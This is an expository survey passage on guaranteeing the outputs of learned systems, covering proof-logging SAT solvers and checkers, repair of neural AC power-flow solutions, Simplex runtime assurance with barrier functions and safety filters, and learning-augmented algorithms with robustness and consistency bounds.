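With such a checker, users can accept answers from code that nobody has read. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, had an AI agent write new solvers for each of 189 families of satisfiability problems. The new solvers scored 12 times better on average than the best of four recent competition winners, or 5 times better with checking time included. The score combines speed with the number of problems solved. A solver the team built from over a hundred prototypes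 won its track at the 2026 SAT Competition.

The team also ran the solvers on families other than their own, which is a severe distribution shift. Most solvers quickly returned "unknown". Only seven pairings of a solver with an unfamiliar family led to rejected answers, and one of these was a real error. That solver read its input in blocks of 64 kilobytes and lost any minus sign at the end of a block, which turned "not x" into "x". In the other six cases, a bug in a program that prepares proofs for the verified checker caused it to reject correct answers, which wastes time but does not let a wrong answer through.

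Proof logs can also show that an answer is optimal. If costs are whole numbers and a plan costs 10, the solver has to prove that no plan costs 9 or less. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes proof logs of this kind for planning problems. They can be checked in time polynomial in their length.

But certificates can be very long. Philipp's tests included proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes, though his verified checker was as fast as the best unverified one. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) studies a solver that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Writing the log typically added 19% to the solving time, but checking it took about 43 times as long as solving, with a checker not yet optimised for the task. For one of Green and colleagues' families, a 917-fold advantage over conventional solvers became a disadvantage once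 checking time was included, because the agent had found a quick way to produce proofs that were slow to check.

A proof log is also only as trustworthy as its checker. Philipp found errors in three proof checkers and five solvers. Four of the solvers could wrongly report "unsatisfiable", and the fifth produced valid proofs about a different problem than the one it was given. An early version of his own checker still passed verification after a deliberate change that made it print "verified" for every proof it rejected. The formal proof covered the checking but not the code that printed the result, so he extended the proof to cover that code.

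Even a perfect checker can confirm an answer only for the problem as written. *The Refutation Gap* searches for the smallest possible programs, and to save time its formulas exclude some candidates as redundant. The proof log shows that a formula has no solution, but not that excluding those candidates was safe.

### Repairing an infeasible answer

An infeasible answer may be close to a good one, and a repair step can then make it usable. Suppose the solver in the generator example had proposed 50 and 30 megawatts, 20 short of demand. Klamkin and colleagues' repair step raises each generator's output by the same fraction of its spare capacity. The two generators have 10 and 70 megawatts to spare, 80 in total, so each uses a quarter of its spare capacity, and the new outputs are 52.5 and 47.5. This formula always balances supply with demand if the generators have enough capacity.

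AC optimal power flow has no such formula because its physical equations are nonlinear. *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network for this problem that works on grids of up to 10,000 nodes. The paper acknowledges that the network's output may not be exactly feasible and offers two remedies.

One is projection, which looks for the feasible point x closest to the network's answer x̂:

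minimise the distance from x to x̂, subject to all the constraints on x

The projected answer obeys the constraints but may not be the cheapest. On a grid of 10,000 nodes, projected answers cost 0.57% too much. The other remedy is to give the prediction to a conventional solver as a warm start. The solver runs until it meets its own tests for feasibility and cost, so its answer is as trustworthy as usual. On a model of the Texas grid, warm starts cut the number of solver steps by a factor of about 7.5. Klamkin and colleagues cite speed-ups of 2 to 25 times in earlier work on warm starts, far smaller than the speed-up when most problems skip the solver altogether.

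Projection can fail because it has to satisfy the same nonlinear constraints as the original problem. The feasible points may also form separate regions, and the nearest region may not contain the best answer. Bhan and colleagues prove that the projection is unique and lands in the right region if the prediction is close enough to a local optimum. How close it must be depends on the constraints around that optimum, which the operator does not know in advance. In their tests, the projection succeeded for every network they had fine-tuned to a particular grid.

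Training can reduce how much repair an answer needs. In *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026) penalise their network during training according to how far the repair step has to move its answer. The network starts from the DC approximation, a linear model of the grid that operators already use.

The schedules from that approximation need repair too. They never satisfy the full equations, because the approximation ignores voltage variations and the power lost in transmission, so operators adjust them by rules of thumb. *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow* (Johnson and Shin, 2026) estimates the smallest adjustment that would work. On average, it changes the output of generators with 15.6% of total capacity and raises the cost by 1.10%. The paper did not test neural networks,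 but its results show that a learned method with a repair step would often replace a conventional method that also has one.

### When repair fails

In *UNION*, Park, Song and colleagues (2026) report that, after repair, their system's answers met every limit on 99.56% of test problems, including some from the real Korean grid. An operator who solved a similar problem every five minutes would still get an infeasible answer about once a day. The repair step also roughly doubled the computing time.

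Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a larger improvement from a much lower starting point. The company used AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and improves algorithms, on a neural network for AC optimal power flow. The share of problems for which the network found a feasible solution rose from 14% to over 88%. The company writes that this greatly reduces the need for further processing, but does not explain what happens to the remaining 12% or so. Operators cannot run a grid on an infeasible answer, so each of those cases needs a repair or a different solver.

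These failures limit how much time the network can save. Suppose a conventional solver handles all of them and takes equally long on every problem. It still does 12% of its former work, so even if the network takes no time, the combination can be at most 1/0.12, or about 8, times as fast as the solver alone. With the original success rate of 14%, the limit was about 1.2 times. The gain would be smaller if the network tended to fail on problems that are also hard for the solver. The 88% figure also does not measure cost.

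An answer that fails its check is most serious when the operator has a deadline. Klamkin and colleagues designed their solver for large batches of simulations, where a few slow problems hardly affect the total time. In live operation, each problem has its own time limit, and the conventional solver may be slowest when the grid is under strain. Bhan and colleagues found that raising the load on the Texas model by less than 10% increased the solving time from 24 to 83 seconds. An operator who waits for a rejection before starting the conventional solver may therefore run out of time. Starting both solvers at once avoids the delay but saves no computation.

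Checking also uses some of the available time. Green and colleagues gave each solver 10 minutes per problem but allowed the checker 100. A limit that long is acceptable for verifying a circuit design, but not for dispatching power.

### What a check can miss

Checking feasibility usually takes one pass through the constraints, but proving that an answer is optimal can be as hard as finding it. In bin packing, the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin gives a lower limit on the number of bins. In the earlier example with bins of capacity 101, the items have a total size of 1,010, which proves that a packing into 10 bins is optimal. But three items of size 60 need three bins of capacity 100, because no two of them fit together, and their total size of 180 proves only that at least two bins are needed. A checker that relied on total size could not confirm that three is optimal.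 Stronger certificates exist, but most computer scientists believe that no kind of certificate stays short for every instance of such a hard problem.

AC optimal power flow has a similar difficulty. Simplified versions of the problem can provide a lower bound on the cost, but even the best schedule may cost more than that bound, so a checker may be unable to prove that a schedule is optimal. It can still confirm that the schedule is feasible and within some percentage of the optimum, which may be all an operator needs.

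A series of decisions can end badly even if each one is acceptable. The learned job scheduler that sent 76% of jobs to one slow server broke no rule with any single assignment, so a checker that tested only whether each assignment was legal would have approved them all.

The same thing can happen with safety limits. Suppose a small grid has a 100-megawatt generator and a battery that holds 40 megawatt-hours. Between 5 and 6 pm, demand is 90 megawatts. To save fuel, a learned controller takes 40 megawatts from the battery and 50 from the generator, which is within every limit. In the next hour, demand rises to 130 megawatts. The battery is now empty, so the grid is 30 megawatts short and no solver can find a feasible answer. The generator could have met the earlier demand alone and left the battery full. To prevent the shortage, a checker would have had to confirm that the grid could still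 meet demand after the first decision.

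## How does a fallback take over from a learned controller?

As the battery example showed, a controller can obey every limit and still leave the system with no safe way to continue. Controllers that act many times a second need a check that rules this out before each command takes effect.

In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor overrides or replaces an unproved controller during operation. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues proposed in the 1990s. According to *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026), the original purpose of Simplex was to let engineers test complex new controllers safely on critical systems. Engineers now also use it for neural networks.

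### How Simplex works

A Simplex design pairs the learned controller with a fallback, which is a trusted and usually simpler controller. A monitor applies the switching condition, the test that decides when the fallback must take over. In each control period, which may last a few milliseconds or several seconds, the following happens:

1. Sensors measure the state of the system, such as a car's position and speed.
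2. The learned controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor works out whether the fallback could still keep the system safe if this command ran for one full period.
4. If it could, the command takes effect. If not, the fallback takes control.

The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight in May 2016 on which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The monitor then detected an imminent crash, and the fallback rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

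### Why the system stays safe

The monitor needs to check that the current state is recoverable, meaning that the fallback can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. This is stricter than checking that the system is safe at the moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but certainly will.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) defines a switching condition that must trigger if the proposed command could make the system unsafe at any point in the next period or leave it in an unrecoverable state at the end of that period. The condition may also trigger at other times, which reduces performance but does not compromise safety.

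The proof that this works is short. Suppose the system is in a recoverable state at the start of a period.

- If the condition does not trigger, the system stays safe throughout the period and ends it in a recoverable state.
- If the condition triggers, the fallback acts. Because the state was recoverable, the fallback keeps the system safe in this period and can go on doing so, which means that the new state is recoverable too.

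In both cases the next period also begins in a recoverable state, so a system that starts in such a state stays safe in every later period.

The safety proof assumes nothing about how the learned controller chooses its commands, so it holds even if the network is badly trained or under attack. It also still holds after retraining, whereas a record of failure-free hours applies only to the version that was tested. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not repeat the proof when they change the main controller.

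### A braking example

A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds. The learned controller can accelerate by up to 2 m/s², and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s² until the car stops. To be safe, the monitor assumes that the learned controller will accelerate as hard as it can for the next period:

distance covered in the period = 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m
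speed at the end = 20 + 2 × 0.1 = 20.2 m/s
braking distance from that speed = 20.2² / (2 × 5) = 40.8 m

Braking at once would take 40 m, and letting the learned controller act for one more period requires another 2.8 m. The fallback must therefore take over unless at least 42.8 m of road remains.

At NASA, Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, checked the general argument with a proof assistant. They reduced the safety of any Simplex design to three statements that an engineer has to prove for the system at hand:

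1. At the start, the system is safe, and either the monitor's condition for leaving the learned controller in charge holds or the fallback is able to take over.
2. From any safe state, the learned controller cannot make the system unsafe before the next check. If the monitor's condition fails at that check, the fallback is able to take over.
3. Once the fallback takes over, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

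They then applied these statements to a vehicle that starts from rest and must stop short of a wall. The learned controller is a black box that never accelerates harder than the vehicle can brake. While working on the proof, the team discovered that they needed to limit the time between checks. If the vehicle starts 100 m from the wall and can accelerate and brake at 4 m/s², the limit is 5 seconds. In that time it can cover 50 m and reach 20 m/s, and it then needs exactly the remaining 50 m to stop. In a follow-up, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues found similar limits for a drone that follows another drone and for one that moves aside for oncoming traffic.

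### Barrier functions

For a car on a straight road, a simple formula identifies the recoverable states. Designers of more complicated systems often use a barrier function, which is a function of the state that is non-negative on a safe set and serves to prove that the state never leaves that set. If d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the braking strength, a barrier function for the car is

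h = d − v²/(2b)

Here, h is the distance to the obstacle that would remain after an emergency stop. At 20 m/s and 50 m from the obstacle, h is 10 m.

A barrier function must be negative in every unsafe state. While the fallback is in control, it must also satisfy the barrier condition

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all once it gets there. It can therefore never become negative. Under full braking, the car's distance to the obstacle and its stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant and the condition holds.

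Damare and colleagues derive the switching condition from the barrier function. Their monitor uses a Taylor expansion, a polynomial approximation, to predict h one period ahead. It then subtracts an upper bound on the approximation error and switches if the result is zero or less. For the car, the expansion is exact and gives 42.8 m again. The monitor also switches if the state is so near the edge of the modelled range that the error bound might not apply. Evaluating a polynomial takes far less time than computing every state the system might reach.

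Some barrier functions are neural networks and need their own proof. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that the guarantees of quick checks that use a barrier function depend on the function's accuracy, and that a restrictive function makes the monitor overcautious.

### A neural controller for a microgrid

Damare and colleagues tested their design on a microgrid, a small electricity network with its own solar panels, diesel generator and battery. They modelled it in RTDS, a detailed real-time simulator that the power industry uses. The controller had to keep the solar panels' output voltage within 3% of 480 volts, issuing a new command every 3.2 milliseconds.

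The fallback was a droop controller, a conventional method that adjusts the voltage in proportion to changes in power. The team computed a barrier function for it from the microgrid's equations. The learned controller was a neural network with four hidden layers. The team trained it by reinforcement learning on a million simulated steps, with a large penalty for any command that would trigger the switch.

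In ordinary runs on three versions of the microgrid, the network brought the voltage to its target in 68–81 milliseconds on average, compared with 102–116 for the droop controller. It then kept the voltage about four times closer to the target than the droop controller did. The fallback never had to take over in these runs.

To test how early the monitor would react, the team replaced the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. The fallback took over after 127.4 periods on average, about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have passed the limit at 130.2 periods. The team also attacked the network by searching for small changes to its inputs that would make it issue a dangerous command. From 100,000 starting states, they found 19 successful attacks across the three versions. All 19 broke the voltage limit when the network ran alone, but none did when the monitor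 was active.

These results come from a simulator, and the proof applies to a simpler model that ignores the dynamics of the power lines. Voltages in the simulator and the simpler model differed by up to 1.4 volts, and the 2022 proof did not account for this difference. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025) extends the method to models with a known error bound. It also covers systems that switch between modes, such as a battery that charges and discharges.

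### Returning control to the network

In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback stays in control after it takes over. A later version, Neural Simplex, retrains the network while the fallback runs and then returns control to the network. Damare and colleagues used this version in the microgrid. Their monitor returns control when h is large enough to stay positive for m more periods at its current rate of change. This is a rule of thumb, but a premature return cannot cause an accident because the switching condition still applies to every later command.

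While the fallback was active, the network learned from the fallback's commands and from the penalty for its own mistake. With m = 2, the fallback kept control for seven or eight periods on average, and the retrained network remained vulnerable to some of the attacks that had prompted the retraining. With m = 3 or 4, the fallback acted for longer and supplied more training examples, and none of those attacks worked. This is only weak evidence that the network would resist new attacks.

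Control might also pass back and forth between the learned controller and the fallback indefinitely while the system makes no progress. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, control in its design switches only a finite number of times before the system reaches the goal. Each command that the monitor accepts brings the system closer to the goal by a particular measure, and each rejection sets it back by a limited amount.

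### Checking plans instead of proving the fallback

Proving a fallback safe is difficult for many nonlinear systems. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the need for this proof by having the monitor store a complete plan that it has already checked. Each period runs as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
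2. The fallback proposes a plan that starts with this command and ends somewhere the system can stay safe indefinitely. A self-driving car might pull over and park.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If disturbances are possible, it computes every state that the plan could lead to.
4. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the monitor keeps what remains of the old plan.
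5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan.

The stored plan is always safe from the current state. This is true at the start, and it stays true when the system carries out one step of a safe plan or replaces it with another safe plan. Both controllers can therefore be wrong without causing an accident.

A monitor that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. By this theorem, the learned controller keeps control throughout if it always leaves a safe way to continue, the fallback always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

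The design was tested on simulated groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks. When 15 aircraft crossed a circle, the networks alone caused a collision, but adding the monitor kept the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart. But the monitor has to do much more computing during operation, and it still needs an accurate model of the aircraft.

### Shields and filters

A monitor can also correct individual commands without handing control to another controller. A shield does this for systems with a limited number of states and actions. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) explains that software can compute a shield from a model of the system and a safety rule. The software treats the environment as an opponent in a game. It starts with all the states that satisfy the rule and deletes any state from which no action is certain to keep the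 system in the set. It repeats this until no more states can be deleted. The shield then allows only actions that keep the system in the remaining set.

In the battery example, the generator falls 30 megawatts short of demand from 6 pm, so any state with less than 30 megawatt-hours in the battery at that time is unsafe. The battery holds 40 megawatt-hours at 5 pm, so the shield blocks every action that would use more than 10 megawatt-hours before 6 pm. Designers can also apply a shield during training to prevent the policy from carrying out unsafe actions.

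For commands that vary continuously, such as acceleration, a safety filter looks for the safe command closest to the one proposed. If u_des is the learned controller's command and u the filtered one, the filter solves this problem in every period:

minimise (u − u_des)²
subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh, with u within the limits of the machine

This is a quadratic programme, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, provided that the command affects dh/dt linearly. A computer can usually solve a small one within a control period. For the car, the barrier condition becomes

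u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the learned controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The table compares the resulting accelerations in m/s², with braking shown as negative.

| Distance to obstacle | Simplex | Filter with α = 1 | Filter with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 m | 2 | −2.5 | 2 |
| 41 m | −5 | −4.75 | −2.5 |

A small α makes the filter intervene early and gradually, while a large α leaves the learned controller alone for longer but can be unsafe if the filter acts only once per period. With α = 20, the filter would let a car 41 m from the obstacle hold its speed, but a tenth of a second later the car would have 39 m left and need 40 m to stop.

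Filters are smoother than a sudden switch, but they can reduce performance more. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) object that a filter steers a machine away from its limits, where a racing car or an agile drone performs best. When a filter blends the learned command with a backup controller's, the machine follows neither course exactly. Berrueta and colleagues instead use a switch, which leaves the learned controller unaltered until a recovery controller takes over. They prove that if the machine is within a certain distance of a trusted recovery path when it switches, its deviation from that path shrinks exponentially.

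In simulated drone flights past obstacles, this method outperformed two kinds of barrier filter. On a full-size autonomous racing car, it repeatedly recovered the car from aggressive driving in the rain. The proof covers only the recovery controller, so the learned one can be as aggressive as its designers like. But the monitor still has to predict where the car will be at the switch, which is harder when the tyres are sliding.

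### What the proof assumes

A safety proof for a Simplex design or a filter depends on the model of the physical system, the sensors, the timing and the fallback. Small errors in any of these can matter, as the braking example shows.

| Condition | Distance needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| As in the original example | 42.8 m |
| The speedometer reads 0.5 m/s too low | 44.9 m |
| The fallback starts one period late | 45.7 m |
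| A wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s² | 53.0 m |
| The monitor checks only every 0.5 seconds | 54.4 m |

On the wet road, a monitor that still used the 42.8 m limit could let the car hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The proof would contain no mistake, but it would rely on stronger braking than the car can achieve on that road.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees become invalid when the real system differs significantly from its model. Designers can allow for disturbances if they know how large they can be. When the model comes from data, designers may only have a statistical bound on its error. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting such a bound into a barrier filter does not preserve the safety guarantee, because the new filter can cause a distribution shift by leading the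 system into different states.

Sensor errors are especially serious when another neural network interprets the sensor data. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, simulated an aircraft that uses a camera and a network to find its position on a runway. The network had learned from images taken on clear mornings. When rain began 20 seconds into the simulation, its estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs. A filter that relied on the same estimates would have checked the wrong state.

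One solution is a fallback that uses only the sensors that are still reliable. The main controller always keeps the system able to reach a state where those sensors are enough, such as a drone on the ground in a field. A separate monitor checks for signs that the neural network that processes camera images has become unreliable. The monitor's threshold is based on a sample of failures, so the guarantee holds with a chosen probability rather than with certainty. This sample can be far smaller than the one needed to retrain the network, but someone has to anticipate the new conditions and collect the sample.

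Timing is a problem because a monitor cannot check continuously. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) proposes calculating in advance how long each safety check stays valid, so that the software can schedule the next one before that time runs out. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, automatically generate proofs that a monitor checks often enough and that the system returns to a low level of risk within a set time.

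The monitor and fallback must also keep running if the neural software hangs or an attacker takes it over. Nesti and colleagues note that neural networks usually run on large general-purpose software and on chips built for average speed, which makes their response times unpredictable. They put both sides of a Simplex design on one chip and separated them with a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. The network runs under an ordinary operating system such as Linux. The other side handles the sensors and motors, runs the monitor and fallback, and can use an operating system with predictable timing.

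The team tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, and the fallback prevented failures that the learned part would have caused. But isolation does not guarantee that the switching condition is correct. For the pendulum, the team could calculate a region from which the fallback could recover. Equations that cover every danger a rover may meet are difficult to write, so the rover's monitor applies limits to quantities such as speed and distance to obstacles. The evidence for the rover is therefore closer to a test than a proof.

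Finally, a safe fallback has to exist. Maderbacher and colleagues observe that much work on Simplex assumes a verified fallback, and that all the safety guarantees are lost without one. A car can usually stop, but Sinha and colleagues point out that a drone that lands when its camera fails may come down on a road or in a tree. A fallback that is safe for one machine may also fail if many neighbouring machines use theirs at once.

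### Needless switching

The easiest way to protect against errors in the model is to assume the worst. If the car's designers assume that the road is always icy and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the monitor will switch to the fallback at 70 m. On a dry road that is 27 m too early, so the monitor takes control away from the learned controller in many situations it could have handled. If the fallback takes over constantly, the operator gets little benefit from the learned controller and may be tempted to disable the monitor.

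Overcaution can also come from the proof itself. Maderbacher and colleagues explain that methods for computing the recoverable states of a complicated system err towards safety at every step. These errors accumulate, so the region proved recoverable may be much smaller than the true one. They therefore extend the proof during operation. When a command would take the system outside the proved region, the fallback takes over, and the software tries to prove that the fallback would have been safe from the states the command would have led to. If it succeeds, it adds those states to the region, and the monitor no longer intervenes there. If it fails, it looks for a short sequence of commands that would lead back to the proved region. Needless switches become rarer as the system runs, with no loss of safety.

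A monitor can stop a recovery that is going well. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) presents a learned controller that infers during flight how a spacecraft's actuators have failed and adapts to the fault. In simulation, it recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's effect, while a conventional controller with no information about the fault never recovered. But adapting takes time, and the spacecraft may exceed its normal limits before it settles. If the monitor responds by switching the spacecraft into a safe hold and keeping it there, the learned controller cannot complete the recovery.

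Shojaei instead gives the controller a deadline, based on how long successful recoveries have usually taken. The monitor intervenes only if the spacecraft has not recovered by then. With this rule, the controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the monitor still caught failures to recover. Because the deadline is estimated from past recoveries, it is reliable only for faults like those in the sample. Outside the range of its original training, even a retrained controller recovered the spacecraft in only 57–67% of cases.

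Waiting is also acceptable only where a delay does no harm. A spacecraft far from any obstacle can tumble for a while without hitting anything, but a car 42 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s has to brake at once.

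## Can losses be capped when the risk is poor performance rather than danger?

A Simplex monitor keeps a system out of unsafe states, but many schedulers, caches and routers have no clear unsafe state. If a cache deletes the wrong file, the next person who wants it waits longer, and if a scheduler runs jobs in a bad order, the results arrive late. One such mistake matters little, but thousands can waste a lot of time and money, so a useful guarantee for these systems is a cap on the total loss.

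An algorithm with predictions, also called a learning-augmented algorithm, can have a cap on losses from poor performance. A learned model supplies a prediction, such as how long a job will run, and a hand-written rule determines how much the algorithm relies on it. The proof covers every possible prediction, so the cap holds however inaccurate the model is.

Designers describe these algorithms with two ratios, each of which is the algorithm's cost divided by the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future. Consistency is the worst ratio when the prediction is right, and robustness is the worst ratio however wrong the prediction is. Lower is better for both, so a robustness of 3 is a stronger guarantee than 5.

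### Renting or buying skis

The standard example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, but does not know how long the season will last. A company choosing whether to rent cloud servers or buy its own machines has the same problem. With hindsight, the skier's lowest possible cost is the number of days in the season or 100, whichever is less.

The classical rule, which uses no prediction, is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. In the worst case, the season ends that same day and the skier has paid 199 instead of 100, a ratio of about 2. No deterministic rule (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee a lower ratio.

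Now suppose a model predicts the length of the season. The obvious policy is to buy on the first day if the model predicts at least 100 days, and otherwise to rent throughout. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; a corrected version of a 2018 paper) shows that this policy is optimal when the prediction is right but puts no cap on the loss when it is wrong. If the model predicts a short season and the season lasts 10,000 days, the skier pays 10,000 instead of 100.

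Their own rule uses a trust parameter λ, between 0 and 1, to set how much to hedge against a wrong prediction. A smaller λ means more trust in the prediction. With λ = 0.5, if the model predicts a long season, the skier buys at the start of day 50. Otherwise, the skier waits until the start of day 200 to buy.

| Prediction | Actual season | Skier pays | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
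| Long | 100 days or more | 49 + 100 = 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| Long | Ends on day 50 | 49 + 100 = 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Short | Under 100 days | Rent only | The same | 1 |
| Short | 200 days or more | 199 + 100 = 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

The consistency is therefore about 1.5 and the robustness about 3. For a purchase price b and any λ, the same reasoning gives

long season predicted, prediction right: (λb + b) / b = 1 + λ
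long season predicted, season ends on the day of purchase: (λb + b) / (λb) = 1 + 1/λ
short season predicted, season outlasts the purchase: (b/λ + b) / b = 1 + 1/λ

With λ = 0.1, the consistency is 1.1 but the robustness is 11. With λ = 1, both are 2, as in the classical rule.

A cap of 3 is weaker than the classical cap of 2, so the skier trades some protection for a lower cost when the prediction is right. Suppose the model predicts a long season. If it is right, the skier pays 149 instead of the 199 the classical rule would cost. If the season ends on day 50, the skier still pays 149, but the classical rule would have cost only 50. If these were the only two outcomes, using the prediction would save money on average only if it were right more than about two times in three.

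Kumar and colleagues also prove a limit for predictions that are slightly wrong. If the prediction is off by η days, the ratio is at most

1 + λ + η / ((1 − λ) × lowest possible cost)

If the model predicts 120 days and the season lasts 90, this limit is 2.17 for λ = 0.5. The actual ratio is 149/90, or 1.66.

### A trade-off that no rule can avoid

In *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, Wei and Zhang (2020) prove that no deterministic rule for ski rental can offer a better combination of the two ratios, apart from rounding. Suppose the skis cost 100, the model predicts a very long season, and the rule must have a consistency of 1.5. The rule has to fix a day t to buy the skis.

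1. If the prediction is right, the skier pays t − 1 in rent and 100 for the skis. This may not exceed 150, so t is at most 51.
2. If the season ends on day t instead, the skier has paid t + 99 when t would have been enough. For t = 51 the ratio is 150/51, or 2.94, and for any earlier day it is higher.

Until day t the skier cannot tell which of the two seasons it is, so the rule has to set the same buying day for both. As the price of the skis rises, the lowest achievable robustness approaches 3.

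Choosing the day of purchase at random gives better ratios. With a robustness of 3, the consistency can be as low as about 1.22 if the skis cost many times the daily rent, which Wei and Zhang prove is also the best possible. These ratios are averages over the random choices, so an unlucky skier can pay more. The correction to Kumar and colleagues' paper concerned the randomised rule, for which the 2018 version stated a slightly better robustness than the proof supports. Because of such errors, a certifier who relies on a theorem of this kind has reason to want a machine-checked proof.

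### Caches

Another founding paper of the field, *Competitive caching with machine learned advice* (Lykouris and Vassilvitskii, 2018), concerns caches. A cache holds k items in fast memory, and when a requested item is missing, it has to fetch that item and delete another. It would have the fewest misses if it always deleted the item whose next request is furthest in the future. A model can try to predict these times, but the paper shows that simply trusting the predictions can lead to very poor performance, even when their average error is low.

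For example, a cache with room for two items might receive requests for A, B, C, B, C and so on, alternating between B and C. The model wrongly predicts that someone will soon request A again, but its other predictions are right. The cache keeps A indefinitely while B and C replace each other in the remaining slot, so every request is a miss. An ideal cache would delete A when C is first requested and never miss again. The one wrong prediction therefore keeps causing misses for as long as the requests continue.

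Lykouris and Vassilvitskii avoid this by building the predictions into a classical algorithm called Marker. Marker marks every requested item and deletes only unmarked ones. When it needs space and every item is marked, it clears the marks and starts again. The original version deletes a random unmarked item, while the new one usually deletes the unmarked item whose next request is predicted to come last. In the example, A loses its mark when C arrives and, because nobody requests it again, is deleted at the next miss. The number of misses is always at most a constant times log k times the minimum. Without predictions, the best possible ratio to the minimum also grows in proportion to log k.

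A cap that grows with the size of the cache may be of little use to an operator. *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents GUARD, which can be added to many learned caching rules. It keeps their consistency at exactly 1 and caps their robustness at 2H + 2, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k and k is the number of items the cache can hold. For a cache of 100 items, the cap is about 12.4. If an ideal cache would miss 5% of requests, a cache with GUARD could still miss 62%. If the ideal cache would miss 10%, the cap exceeds 100% and rules out nothing.

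GUARD adds a guarantee where none existed. In their survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) note that its cap on losses applies to guarded versions of LRB and Parrot, two learned caching rules that otherwise have only test results to support them.

Another design, from *Learning-Augmented Heuristics* (2026), gives the trained model less influence by letting it set only a few parameters of a simple caching rule. On 1,035 recordings of production workloads, this reduced misses by more on average than the best existing algorithms did, and it ran as fast as a hand-written heuristic. The paper also reports better robustness, but this was measured on those recordings and is not a proved ratio.

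### Jobs of unknown length

A scheduler often does not know how long its jobs will take. Running the shortest jobs first minimises the sum of their finishing times. A one-hour job followed by a ten-hour job gives a sum of 1 + 11 = 12 hours, while the reverse order gives 10 + 11 = 21. Round-robin, which shares the machine equally among unfinished jobs, finishes them after 2 and 11 hours, for a sum of 13. It needs no predictions, and its sum is never more than twice the minimum. Running jobs in a predicted order has no such cap, because a wrong prediction can put one huge job ahead of any number of small ones.

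Earlier methods hedged by running the predicted schedule and round-robin side by side at fixed rates. Benomar and Perchet (2026), in *Pareto-optimal Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Predictions*, adjust the hedging from moment to moment. Their algorithm tracks the cost so far and the lowest possible cost if every unfinished job ended right now. While the cost so far is below R times that minimum, the machine works only on the next job in the predicted schedule. When the cost reaches that limit, the algorithm gives the other jobs just enough time to keep the cost from exceeding it.

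Every deterministic algorithm with a robustness of R must respect this limit, even when the prediction is right. If an algorithm exceeded it, all the unfinished jobs might end a moment later, and the final ratio would be above R. Benomar and Perchet's algorithm hedges only as much as the limit requires, and they prove that no deterministic algorithm can do better. With a robustness of 3, its consistency is about 1.16, compared with 1.5 for the best algorithm from 2025. Benomar and Perchet tested their algorithm only in simulation.

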